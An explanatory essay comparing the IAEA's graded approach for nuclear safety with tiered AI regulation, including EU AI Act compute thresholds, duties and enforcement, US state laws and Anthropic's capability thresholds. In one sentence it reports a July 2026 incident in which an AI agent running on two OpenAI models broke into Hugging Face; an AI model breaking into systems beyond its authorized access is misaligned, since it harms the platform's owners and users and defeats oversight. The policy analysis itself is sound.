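# The IAEA graded approach as a model for tiered frontier AI regulation

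## What the IAEA's graded approach requires

Under the graded approach, a principle of nuclear safety regulation, regulators apply safety requirements more strictly to facilities that could do more harm. A large reactor needs a long safety report, frequent inspections and demanding approvals, while a small teaching reactor that runs too cool to need a heat removal system gets a lighter version of each. The principle comes from the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which most member states have adopted for use in their own regulations. In the past few years, governments and AI companies have begun to sort AI models into similar tiers, with heavier duties for the models they think could do more harm, which raises the question of how far nuclear practice can guide AI regulation.

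### The agency and its standards

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Its Statute took effect in July 1957 and gave it the aim of spreading the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Each country is responsible for regulating safety, including licensing reactors, and the agency supports this work by writing standards and sending review missions.

The graded approach, as a rule for safety regulation, comes from the IAEA's safety standards, which outsiders often confuse with its safeguards. The safety standards are mostly guidance and cover accidents and everyday exposure to radiation. Safeguards are the inspections, under binding agreements with states, through which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The IAEA publishes on the two subjects in separate series, and safeguards have their own glossary (IAEA, 2022). People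 who call for "an IAEA for AI" often have the safeguards inspections in mind.

The IAEA's safety standards do not legally bind member states, as Director General Rafael Mariano Grossi acknowledges in his foreword to *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements* (2023), a guide for research reactors. They do bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in projects that the agency assists. Otherwise, whether the graded approach is binding depends on a country's own laws and the treaties it has accepted. *Graded approach to nuclear safety* (Immonen, 2023), a literature review for the Finnish research centre VTT, gives the example of Finland's Nuclear Energy Act, under which safety requirements must match the risks of using nuclear energy.

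The standards have three levels. At the top, the Safety Fundamentals set out one objective, protecting people and the environment from harmful radiation, and ten principles for achieving it. The Safety Requirements turn those principles into "shall" statements. The Safety Guides recommend ways to meet the requirements and use "should", because an operator may use an equivalent method instead.

### The principle from top to bottom

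The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (SF-1, 2006) includes the graded approach under Principle 5, on the optimization of protection. The resources an operator devotes to safety, and the scope and strictness of regulations, must match "the magnitude of the radiation risks and their amenability to control". How strict the rules should be therefore depends on how far a risk can be controlled, as well as on its size. Natural radiation, for example, exposes people everywhere, but in many situations nobody can do much about it, so adding rules would achieve little.

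One level down in the IAEA's safety standards, the requirements for governments and regulators (GSR Part 1, Rev. 1) apply the principle to resources. Paragraph 4.5 requires a regulator to allocate its resources in proportion to the radiation risks of the facilities and activities it oversees. *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021), an IAEA technical document that is not part of the standards, starts from this paragraph and extends it to everything a regulator does, from writing rules to punishing breaches of them.

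GSR Part 4 (Rev. 1) covers safety assessment, the systematic study of whether a facility meets its safety requirements. Its Requirement 1 ties the scope and detail of that study to the size of the potential radiation risks. Poghosyan (2025), in *IAEA General Safety Requirements GSR Part 4 (Rev.1) Safety Assessment for Facilities*, a set of slides for an IAEA training course, explains that the assessor must consider very improbable events if their consequences could be severe. The assessor must also consider how complex the technology is and how mature it is, meaning whether the designs are proven and whether data exist on how they perform. As the work goes on and the risks become clearer, the assessor must revisit the grade.

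The most specific of these texts is SSR-3, which covers research reactors. Scientists use these reactors to produce neutrons and radiation rather than electricity. Their power ranges from almost zero to several tens of megawatts, so no single way of applying the rules would suit them all. In Requirement 12, the IAEA therefore tells regulators and operators to grade their application of the rules. The grading "shall be commensurate with the potential hazard of the facility" and must be based on safety analysis and regulatory requirements.

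### Hazard and risk

That wording differs from the agency's own definition. The IAEA glossary defines a graded approach as a method of control in which the strictness of the measures matches, as far as practicable, the "likelihood and possible consequences" of losing control and the associated level of risk. The glossary's second sense, which Immonen also quotes, matches safety requirements to the characteristics of a facility and to the size and likelihood of the exposures. Both senses include likelihood, which the phrase "potential hazard" omits.

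A hazard is the harm something could do, not counting any safeguards, while risk is the likelihood and severity of harm once safeguards are taken into account.

A large research reactor inside an excellent containment building can be high in hazard but low in risk. Its core holds enough radioactive material to endanger people beyond the site fence, but the containment makes a serious release very unlikely. A regulator who grades by hazard puts the reactor in the top class and applies the requirements in full, while one who grades by risk could place it lower, perhaps level with a much smaller reactor in an ordinary building.

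It makes sense to begin with hazard because containment keeps the risk low only while somebody tests and maintains it, and the grade helps decide how often that happens. If a reactor received light supervision because its containment was strong, that supervision could let the containment deteriorate. The low grade would then depend on a safeguard that no longer worked as assumed.

However, the IAEA does not fully separate hazard from risk. The factors in SSR-3 for deciding whether to grade a requirement include safeguards, namely the quality of the containment and the reactor's built-in and additional safety features. In the 2023 guide, the IAEA first defines the graded approach by the "risks associated with a research reactor" and a few pages later sorts reactors by potential hazard. The most natural reading is that hazard determines a reactor's starting class, and analysis of its particular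 systems then determines how each requirement applies. A hazardous but well-contained reactor would then start in a high class, and its operator would have to argue for lighter treatment one requirement at a time. But a regulator who counted the containment in full when setting the starting class could also find support in the text.

### Waivers, exemptions and optimization

Under paragraph 1.7 of the 2023 guide, every safety requirement applies to every type of research reactor, and none may be waived, even when its application is graded. For example, the safety analysis report, the main document an operator submits for authorization, may be far less extensive for a reactor with low potential hazard than for a high-power one, but SSR-3 still requires it to cover every listed topic.

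This ban is stricter than the agency's earlier position. Under the IAEA's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements* (2012), which the 2023 guide replaced, grading already gave no relief from a requirement, but the agency pointed to a separate process for waiving one. National practice can be even looser. Immonen reports that the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission insists grading does not relax requirements. Yet the commission also lets an applicant propose not meeting a detailed requirement by arguing that the design meets the broader safety requirement above it. This comes close to a waiver, although the applicant still has to make the case.

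Exemption applies at the other end of the scale, to sources of radiation too weak to be worth regulating. The IAEA glossary defines an exemption level as a value at or below which a source can be released from some or all regulatory control. Regulators express this level in physical quantities such as total activity or dose rate, and they can also exempt sources case by case. Grading then applies to whatever remains under control. An exemption reflects a judgement that a source's risk does not warrant the control. It does not mean that the source is harmless, because the agency's standards assume that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk.

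Optimization is harder to separate from grading, partly because SF-1 puts both under the same principle. Optimizing protection means providing the highest level of safety that is reasonably achievable. The IAEA treats it as one of the three principles of radiation protection, along with justification (the benefits of an activity must outweigh its risks) and dose limits. In training slides on its basic radiation protection standards, the IAEA (2025) lists the use of a graded approach as a further item alongside these three.

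Optimization concerns how well people are protected, while grading concerns how strictly the rules apply and how much analysis, paperwork and supervision go into showing that the operator has met them. Under optimization, an operator who already meets the legal dose limit must still look for reasonable ways to reduce doses further. A low-hazard reactor may therefore have a short safety report and few inspections, but its operator must still keep staff doses as low as reasonably achievable. This duty is especially important in research reactors. The IAEA notes in SSR-3 that most of them pose less danger to the public than power stations do, but may pose more to their staff, who have easier access to radiation and radioactive material.

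### What the principle is for

The IAEA's *Applying the graded approach*, a leaflet for regulators, recommends grading as a way to use resources better and make regulatory control more effective. These aims are connected because regulators generally have limited money and staff, and an inspector who spends a week at a harmless laboratory has less time to check safety at a large reactor. Proportionate rules also spare operators needless burdens, which the agency treats as a legitimate concern. Under SF-1, states should protect people without "unduly limiting" the activities that give rise to radiation risks.

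Regulators find the principle easier to accept than to carry out. IAEA missions that reviewed national regulators found that states understood and applied the graded approach differently, and most of the reviews included recommendations or suggestions about it. Member states also told the IAEA that they still had difficulty applying it in a systematic and documented way. Immonen goes further and concludes that the graded approach in nuclear safety is still a concept and needs a framework that most users could apply. That seems a little harsh for research reactors, where the IAEA gives recommendations requirement by requirement, but it is a fair warning for everyone else. A legislator who borrows the graded approach for another technology gets a widely shared principle and many worked examples, but no formula that turns a facility's features into a grade.

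### Why people compare AI tiers with it

The most common measure in AI regulation is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have fractional parts. A developer can estimate the total before training starts from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, which is convenient for lawmakers who want to know in advance which models deserve attention. The EU AI Act, for example, uses a compute threshold to help identify its upper tier of general-purpose models.

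Tiered AI regulation resembles nuclear grading because regulators in both fields oversee objects that differ enormously in how much harm they could do. They have too few experts to examine every one closely, so they look for features that show where strict rules belong. The EU AI Act draws on product safety law, so the resemblance does not mean that AI tiers derive from nuclear regulation. Different tiers also correspond to different nuclear concepts. A threshold below which a developer has no duties resembles an exemption level, whereas a set of duties that applies to every developer but varies in strictness is much closer to what the IAEA means by grading.

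A reactor's power is a fairly direct guide to its hazard, because a core that runs at higher power builds up more radioactive fission products. Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, which is a much less direct guide to the harm the model could do.

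## How nuclear regulators grade hazards and requirements

A reactor's grade depends on more than its power. The IAEA's 2023 guide for research reactors recommends grading in two steps. The regulator and the operator first place the whole reactor in a hazard category, based on how far its radiation could reach. They then decide how much analysis, testing, approval and oversight each safety requirement needs at that reactor.

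### Hazard categories

A reactor is in the high category if it could create a significant radiation hazard beyond the site boundary, the medium category if the hazard would stop at the boundary, and the low category if the hazard would stay inside the reactor hall and the experimental areas connected to it.

High-hazard reactors tend to have high power, a large inventory of radioactive material or high-pressure experiments. Medium-hazard reactors usually run at up to a few megawatts, and low-hazard ones usually have low power or a small inventory. These features are only examples, and no fixed power level separates the categories.

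The IAEA lists eleven factors to consider alongside these descriptions. Power comes first, partly because the fission products in a powerful core keep producing heat after shutdown, which can damage the fuel if cooling fails. The source term, meaning the radioactive material that an accident could release, is second. Others include the quality of the containment, the experiments run in the reactor, and the site, because a release near a town does more harm and some sites are prone to earthquakes.

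The IAEA does not assign weights to these factors. Experts combine them by judgement, which they must document and submit for review. Two competent regulators could still disagree about a borderline reactor.

For some dangers, the agency recommends a much simpler test. To decide whether a reactor needs a full earthquake study, the assessor assumes that an earthquake releases the entire radioactive inventory. If even this release would not have unacceptable consequences for workers, the public or the environment, the operator may skip the study. The assessor does not count on containment or any other safeguard, so nobody has to argue about how well they would work.

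### The same requirements at two reactors

In the second step, engineers ask what would happen if a component or procedure failed. Worse consequences call for more rigorous analysis, more frequent testing and stricter approvals. In the same reactor, some of the instruments that trigger an emergency shutdown could need testing every day, while a sump pump could go longer between tests.

The table compares the IAEA's recommendations for a teaching reactor that needs no heat removal system with those for a research reactor of tens of megawatts in the high category.

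| Requirement | Very low-power reactor | Reactor of tens of megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Confine radioactive material | A building that need not hold pressure, with ventilation to control releases | Possibly a containment structure that can hold pressure |
| Cool the core after a loss of coolant | Possibly no emergency system, if safety analysis shows that none is necessary | Possibly a system that collects the lost water in a sump and returns it to the core |
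| Keep staff trained | The same theory course, then perhaps a few days of training a year | The same theory course, then up to a few weeks of training a year |
| Be able to shut down the reactor | Applies in full | Applies in full |

The teaching reactor needs no waiver to operate without emergency cooling, because the requirement applies only where a reactor needs such a system to prevent fuel damage. The operator has to show through safety analysis that this reactor does not. The shutdown requirements are less flexible. Every research reactor must be able to shut down and stay shut down, and no single failure may disable the shutdown system. Grading affects only details such as the number of redundant channels.

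The safety analysis is also simpler at a small reactor. Its operator can combine several accidents into one hypothetical event, worse than any of them, and show that the reactor would still meet the safety criteria. A high-hazard reactor might not meet the criteria in such a severe event, so its operator usually has to analyse many accidents separately and in detail. The small reactor's large safety margin makes the shorter analysis possible, but the operator must still demonstrate that margin.

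### Unproven technology

This method depends on knowing how components behave, which engineers learn largely from experience and record in codes and standards. Where no code covers a component, SSR-3 allows the operator to rely on related standards, tests or analysis if it justifies the choice. If the design departs from established engineering practice, the operator must set up a process to demonstrate safety and then monitor the component in service.

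For example, an operator who chooses fuel that has already been qualified can draw on existing analyses and experiments. An operator who chooses a new type of fuel assembly needs a qualification programme, even if the two reactors have the same power and similar sites.

In its 2021 technical document for regulators, the IAEA includes how well proven a technology is among the factors that determine a facility's grade. It also advises regulators to spend more effort on a review when the applicant uses new design features or computer models, or when the analysis shows only a small margin to a safety limit.

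Regulators have less evidence about the safety of a new design than an old one, even though the new design may well be safer, and a mistake in its safety analysis is more likely to go unnoticed. Extra scrutiny makes up for the missing experience and should become less necessary as experience accumulates.

The IAEA suggests, however, that newer reactors may need fewer inspections, because they rely more on passive safety systems, which work without pumps or other active parts, and their designers calculate a lower probability of core damage. Fewer inspections are reasonable once a design has run for some years. Cutting them for the first reactor of its kind would be premature, because little operating experience has tested the calculation.

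### The regulator's own decisions

A regulator must also grade its own work. For this, the IAEA's technical document sets out three steps:

1. Identify the decision.
2. Find the factors that bear on it and rank them by their importance to safety.
3. Combine the factors, usually through the judgement of a group of experts, and decide.

If the operator of a high-hazard reactor applies to use a new type of fuel, the regulator must first decide how deeply to review the application. The factors include the reactor's hazard category, the novelty of the fuel, the margin to temperature limits and any review by another country's regulator. Experts rank these factors, and the regulator assigns staff and records its reasons. If it has too few fuel specialists, it can postpone less important work or bring in an outside technical organisation.

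The same steps apply to other decisions. In licensing, they help determine how much detail an applicant must provide and how senior the approving official must be. After an incident, a regulator might send one inspector for an event of little safety importance and a team for a serious one. In enforcement, a deliberate or repeated violation calls for a stronger response, while an operator that finds and reports its own mistake may receive a lighter one.

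The IAEA does not prescribe one way of ranking the factors, because national practices differ. Some factors have little to do with radiation, such as the number of facilities a regulator oversees, the level of public interest and the urgency of an application. These are real constraints on a public body, but a regulator that gives them much weight is no longer grading by risk alone.

### A formula for radioactive sources

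Regulators have a formula for grading radioactive sources, such as the capsules hospitals use to treat cancer, but they have none for reactors. In *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005), the IAEA ranks sources in five categories so that regulators can match their controls to the danger.

The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories by the ratio A/D. A is the source's activity, the number of atoms that decay each second. D, the "dangerous quantity" for that radioactive material, is the activity at which a source could severely injure people if nobody controlled it. Category 1, the most dangerous, begins at a ratio of 1,000. Category 2 begins at 10, Category 3 at 1 and Category 4 at 0.01. Category 5 covers weaker sources that are still above the exemption level.

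Cobalt-60, which some hospitals use in radiotherapy machines, shows how the formula works. In the US rules, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, Category 1 begins at 30 terabecquerels (TBq) of cobalt-60, or 30 trillion decays per second. That amount corresponds to a ratio of 1,000, so D is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 0.03 TBq. A machine with a 150 TBq source has a ratio of 150 ÷ 0.03, or 5,000, which puts it well inside Category 1.

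According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page *Categories of radiation sources*, someone who handled an unsecured Category 1 source for more than a few minutes would probably suffer permanent injury. Standing near the unshielded material for between a few minutes and an hour would probably be fatal.

Cobalt-60 loses half its activity about every 5.3 years, so after roughly twelve years the source would fall below 30 TBq and, by the ratio alone, into Category 2. In its guidance, the NRC also combines sources at a site by dividing the amount of each material by the limit for that material and adding the results. The limit for cobalt-60 is 0.3 TBq, so two sources of 0.2 TBq would exceed it together even though each is under it.

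The division is simple because most of the difficulty is in working out D. According to the IAEA's categorization guide, the system is based mainly on deterministic health effects, which are injuries, such as burns and radiation sickness, that appear above a certain dose and get worse as the dose rises. To calculate D, specialists model how people might come into contact with an uncontrolled source, what dose they would receive and what injuries would follow.

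Activity alone would be a poor guide to hazard. Fifty TBq of cobalt-60 falls in Category 1, but the same activity of gadolinium-153 falls in Category 2, because Category 1 for gadolinium-153 begins at 1,000 TBq. The D values correct for this difference between radionuclides, whereas compute thresholds for AI models have no comparable correction.

The formula is of little use for assessing cancer risk, because cancer can follow from doses too low to cause immediate injury. It also does not work for some machines that produce radiation. In *Categorization of Generators and Other Radiation Sources* (2025), Jamaica's Hazardous Substances Regulatory Authority puts high-energy linear accelerators in Category 1. These machines generate their beams electrically, so they have no radioactive source whose activity could be divided by D. The authority's table therefore offers an alternative test for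 Category 1, whether something is "personally extremely dangerous", which is a matter of judgement.

### How grading goes wrong

IAEA peer reviewers often recommend that national regulators improve their grading. When reviewers examined the IAEA's own system for regulating radiation safety, they also told the agency to finish and adopt graded procedures for authorization and to develop a graded inspection programme (World Nuclear News, *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*).

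These findings do not show that the facilities are unsafe. In its report on a review of the UK, the IAEA (2024) warns that the number of recommendations "is in no way a measure" of the state of a country's safety infrastructure. Many regulators have long given more attention to the more important hazards without calling it a graded approach. Doing so systematically is harder, and the IAEA admits that its guidance was not available in a coherent framework. Without written criteria, a regulator cannot easily show why it treated two similar facilities differently, or notice that it should not have.

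One mistake is to grade tasks by appearance. The IAEA gives the example of regenerating the resin that purifies water. If the water is for a storage tank, the job is routine and a short procedure is enough. But if the same kind of resin purifies the reactor's cooling water, an error could send resin into the core, so the procedure needs much more detail and a stringent review. Even the routine job becomes more serious if workers dry the resin, because drying can release radioactive material into the air.

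Overly strict regulation can also reduce safety. Frequent tests find more faults, but each test is a chance for someone to make a mistake and leave the equipment in worse condition. The IAEA therefore advises operators to balance the benefit of finding faults against the risk of causing them. It also warns that very detailed regulations can leave operators little room to grade requirements.

### The dispute over proportion

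Whether nuclear regulation is too strict has become a political question, particularly in Britain and the United States. The British government asked a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to propose radical reforms that would speed up nuclear projects without compromising safety. The taskforce delivered its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), in November 2025. According to the World Nuclear News article *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*, the report makes 47 recommendations, and one of the main ones is to clarify how much risk is tolerable and what counts as a proportionate response.

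The taskforce blamed an overly conservative culture that put process first. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the taskforce wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to set the national standard for tolerable risk. It also wanted safety cases, the documents in which operators argue that their plants are safe, to become working documents for operators again rather than paperwork for winning approval.

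The government largely agreed. In a statement to Parliament, the energy minister, Michael Shanks (2026), accepted that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" but also noted the country's strong safety culture. Under British law, operators must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Ministers will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

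The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large AI companies, published *Fission for Algorithms*, in which Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the AI industry wants electricity sooner than anyone can build nuclear plants, and that the resulting efforts to fast-track projects raise serious safety concerns. In an adaptation of the report, *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, the institute says that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years and cannot safely match the pace of AI.

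Its criticism is aimed mainly at the United States. In *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, the institute objects to presidential orders directing the NRC to set shorter licensing timelines and to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation exposure limits. It argues that both departments have an incentive to speed up AI adoption and lack relevant experience.

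Fingleton's complaint fits the graded approach, because regulators who demand the same caution everywhere are grading badly and wasting effort that could go into larger risks. But high costs and long delays do not show which requirements are excessive. To relax a requirement, a regulator still needs an analysis showing that the risk is lower than the requirement was designed for.

The strongest argument against fast-tracking concerns deadlines. The IAEA's method calls for a longer review of a new design, and a timetable that ignores novelty prevents this. However, the IAEA's technical document lists the urgency of a licensing request among the factors that may affect a decision to accept a departure from the rules. An operator in a hurry could cite this in its favour, even though urgency does not reduce the hazard.

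Guerra and Khlaaf also question whether nuclear risks are worth taking if the electricity goes to AI companies instead of the public. This argument concerns justification, which is separate from grading. It could be a reason not to build a plant, but it has no bearing on how strictly to regulate a plant once it exists.

The two sides differ most clearly over political control. The British taskforce wants ministers to decide how much risk is tolerable, while the AI Now Institute wants to protect the American regulator from political pressure. IAEA standards already expect governments to set national safety policy, so they are compatible with a general limit in law. Political pressure to finish a particular review by a set date is harder to reconcile with the standards, because reviewers may find halfway through that the design needs more work.

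## How AI laws and company policies sort models into tiers

Most AI lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need stricter rules, because they have no equivalent of the distance a reactor's radiation could travel. AI companies instead test their models for specific dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act combines the two methods. Its upper tier is meant for models with exceptionally strong capabilities, and the usual evidence of these is a large amount of training compute.

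### A product safety law

The AI Act is based on product safety law. Under EU rules for products such as machinery, the manufacturer must show that a product meets safety requirements before selling it, often by following a technical standard, and then mark it with the letters CE. The AI Act takes the same approach to AI. Its definitions, as they appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include CE marking, product recalls and "notified bodies", the outside organisations that test and certify products. The Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market as well as protect people, whereas protection is the only objective of the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals.

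The EU AI Act classifies AI systems separately from AI models. A system is a usable product, such as a chatbot, and usually contains a model along with an interface and other parts. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for systems, based on what people use them for. Software that sorts CVs is high-risk, for example, and some uses, such as social scoring, are banned. General-purpose models have their own two tiers, and a model's tier does not depend on the product that contains it.

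In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the articles that sort general-purpose models or set their providers' duties.

### The two tiers for general-purpose models

The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The Act defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a compute threshold as a guide. A model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Tech Jack Solutions estimates that most capable commercial language models exceed this threshold.

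The figure is only indicative. A model that exceeds it but can do just one narrow task does not meet the definition in the Act. However, a small variant of a larger model still counts if the larger one met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should judge with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for these capabilities, presuming that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for the lower tier. Recital 111, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors"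 of a model's capabilities and the risks that come with them.

A systemic risk stems from these capabilities and could spread widely, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples, quoted in Fortune (2026), include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A July 2026 incident involved two of these. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face.

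The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, has three months to block a change and can extend that period by three more. The text in force since 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

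### Estimating a model's training compute

For the usual type of language model, developers can estimate training compute from a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. About two are used to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

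Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is well above 10²³ but below 10²⁵, so the model is general-purpose and the presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply. Now take a model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The larger model is above the threshold, and the smaller one would be too if the developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

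The formula gives only an estimate, and the threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. Two developers could count that compute differently, for example by including different preliminary steps. Under Article 53, the Commission may specify how providers measure and calculate the figures they document, so that those figures are comparable.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

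The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for the upper tier, or of learning that it will meet it. Since a provider can calculate compute from its training plans, it may have to notify the Commission long before the model is finished.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider does not support this argument well enough, the Commission must reject it and the model stays in the upper tier. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. If so, a provider could not avoid the upper tier by showing that it has good content filters, and the Commission would be grading by hazard rather than risk.

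The Commission can also designate a model for the upper tier even if it hasn't passed the threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria for designation. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists, among others, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission also lists capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. For models that power AI agents, which can act on their surroundings as well as answer questions, the Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy and tool use "can be decisive".

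The list in Annex XIII resembles the IAEA's factors for research reactors. Both combine an easily measured quantity with features that call for expert judgement, and neither assigns weights. But nuclear regulators consider all of the IAEA's factors for every research reactor, while the Commission needs Annex XIII only for models that the compute threshold misclassifies.

A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

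### What each tier must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives all providers of general-purpose models duties that are mainly about documents. *Article 55*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four further duties for providers of upper-tier models.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes, unless open source | Yes |
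| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open source | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack | No | Yes |

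To count as open source here, a model must have published parameters and architecture information, and a licence that lets others use, modify and share it. The provider of such a model has only two of the eight duties if the model is in the lower tier, but all eight if it is in the upper tier. The difference makes sense because, after publishing a model, its provider can no longer control who uses it or recall every copy.

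Companies that adapt somebody else's model usually take on fewer duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification creates a new model, so a firm that lightly retrains an existing model does not normally become its provider.

The provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission and meet its duties but, unlike a reactor operator, does not need a licence or other approval before releasing the model.

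### How the Code of Practice varies the effort

Article 55 states the four extra duties briefly and does not specify how many tests a provider should run or how many people should work on safety. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

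Most of the relevant providers have signed. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The Code allows the effort required of providers to vary within the upper tier. Under Commitment 8, for example, every signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, and must give the people responsible "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these measures partly through proportionality, the general principle of EU law that burdens should not exceed what their purpose requires. A provider whose only model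 is just above the threshold could therefore reasonably have a smaller safety team than a provider with several of the most capable models in the world.

The Code also allows a provider to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. Such a model may go without the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. A nuclear operator benefits similarly from choosing a fuel with an established safety record. More autonomous models require more work because the Code's risk assessments cover how a model acts as an agent.

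The EU's system comes closest to IAEA grading where it lets the provider judge first how much work is appropriate, though the Commission can disagree.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can now request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the office prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if they fail.

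The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, and for a start-up it could be more than a year's earnings. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the provider had made.

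The AI Office has few people for this work. Officials told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

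Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers developing the most capable models. The IAEA wants nuclear regulators to use their resources in the same way. The compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP helps by producing a short list of candidates, but it does not rank them, so the office still has to decide which models deserve the closest attention.

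### Compute thresholds in the United States

The main American threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, which roughly adjusted for the kind of danger involved. The EU's single threshold makes no such adjustment. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

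California kept the 10²⁶ figure in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and added a revenue test. Developers of models above the threshold must publish basic safety information and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The revenue test measures a company's ability to bear the burden of compliance, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A small company with a dangerous model would have lighter duties than a large company with a safer one. The test spares start-ups costs they may not be able to afford, but it departs from the IAEA's principle that rules should be stricter where the risk is greater.

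Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes, including the revenue test, that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be in the EU's upper tier but below both states' thresholds. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceed all three thresholds.

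### Capability thresholds in company policies

A company that uses capability thresholds describes a dangerous ability in advance and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company applies stronger safeguards, however much compute went into training. Anthropic introduced this method in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It modeled the policy's numbered AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

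A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For such a model, Anthropic's policy called for AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which made it harder to steal the model or get dangerous help from it.

Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Nuclear regulators are similarly cautious about new reactor designs.

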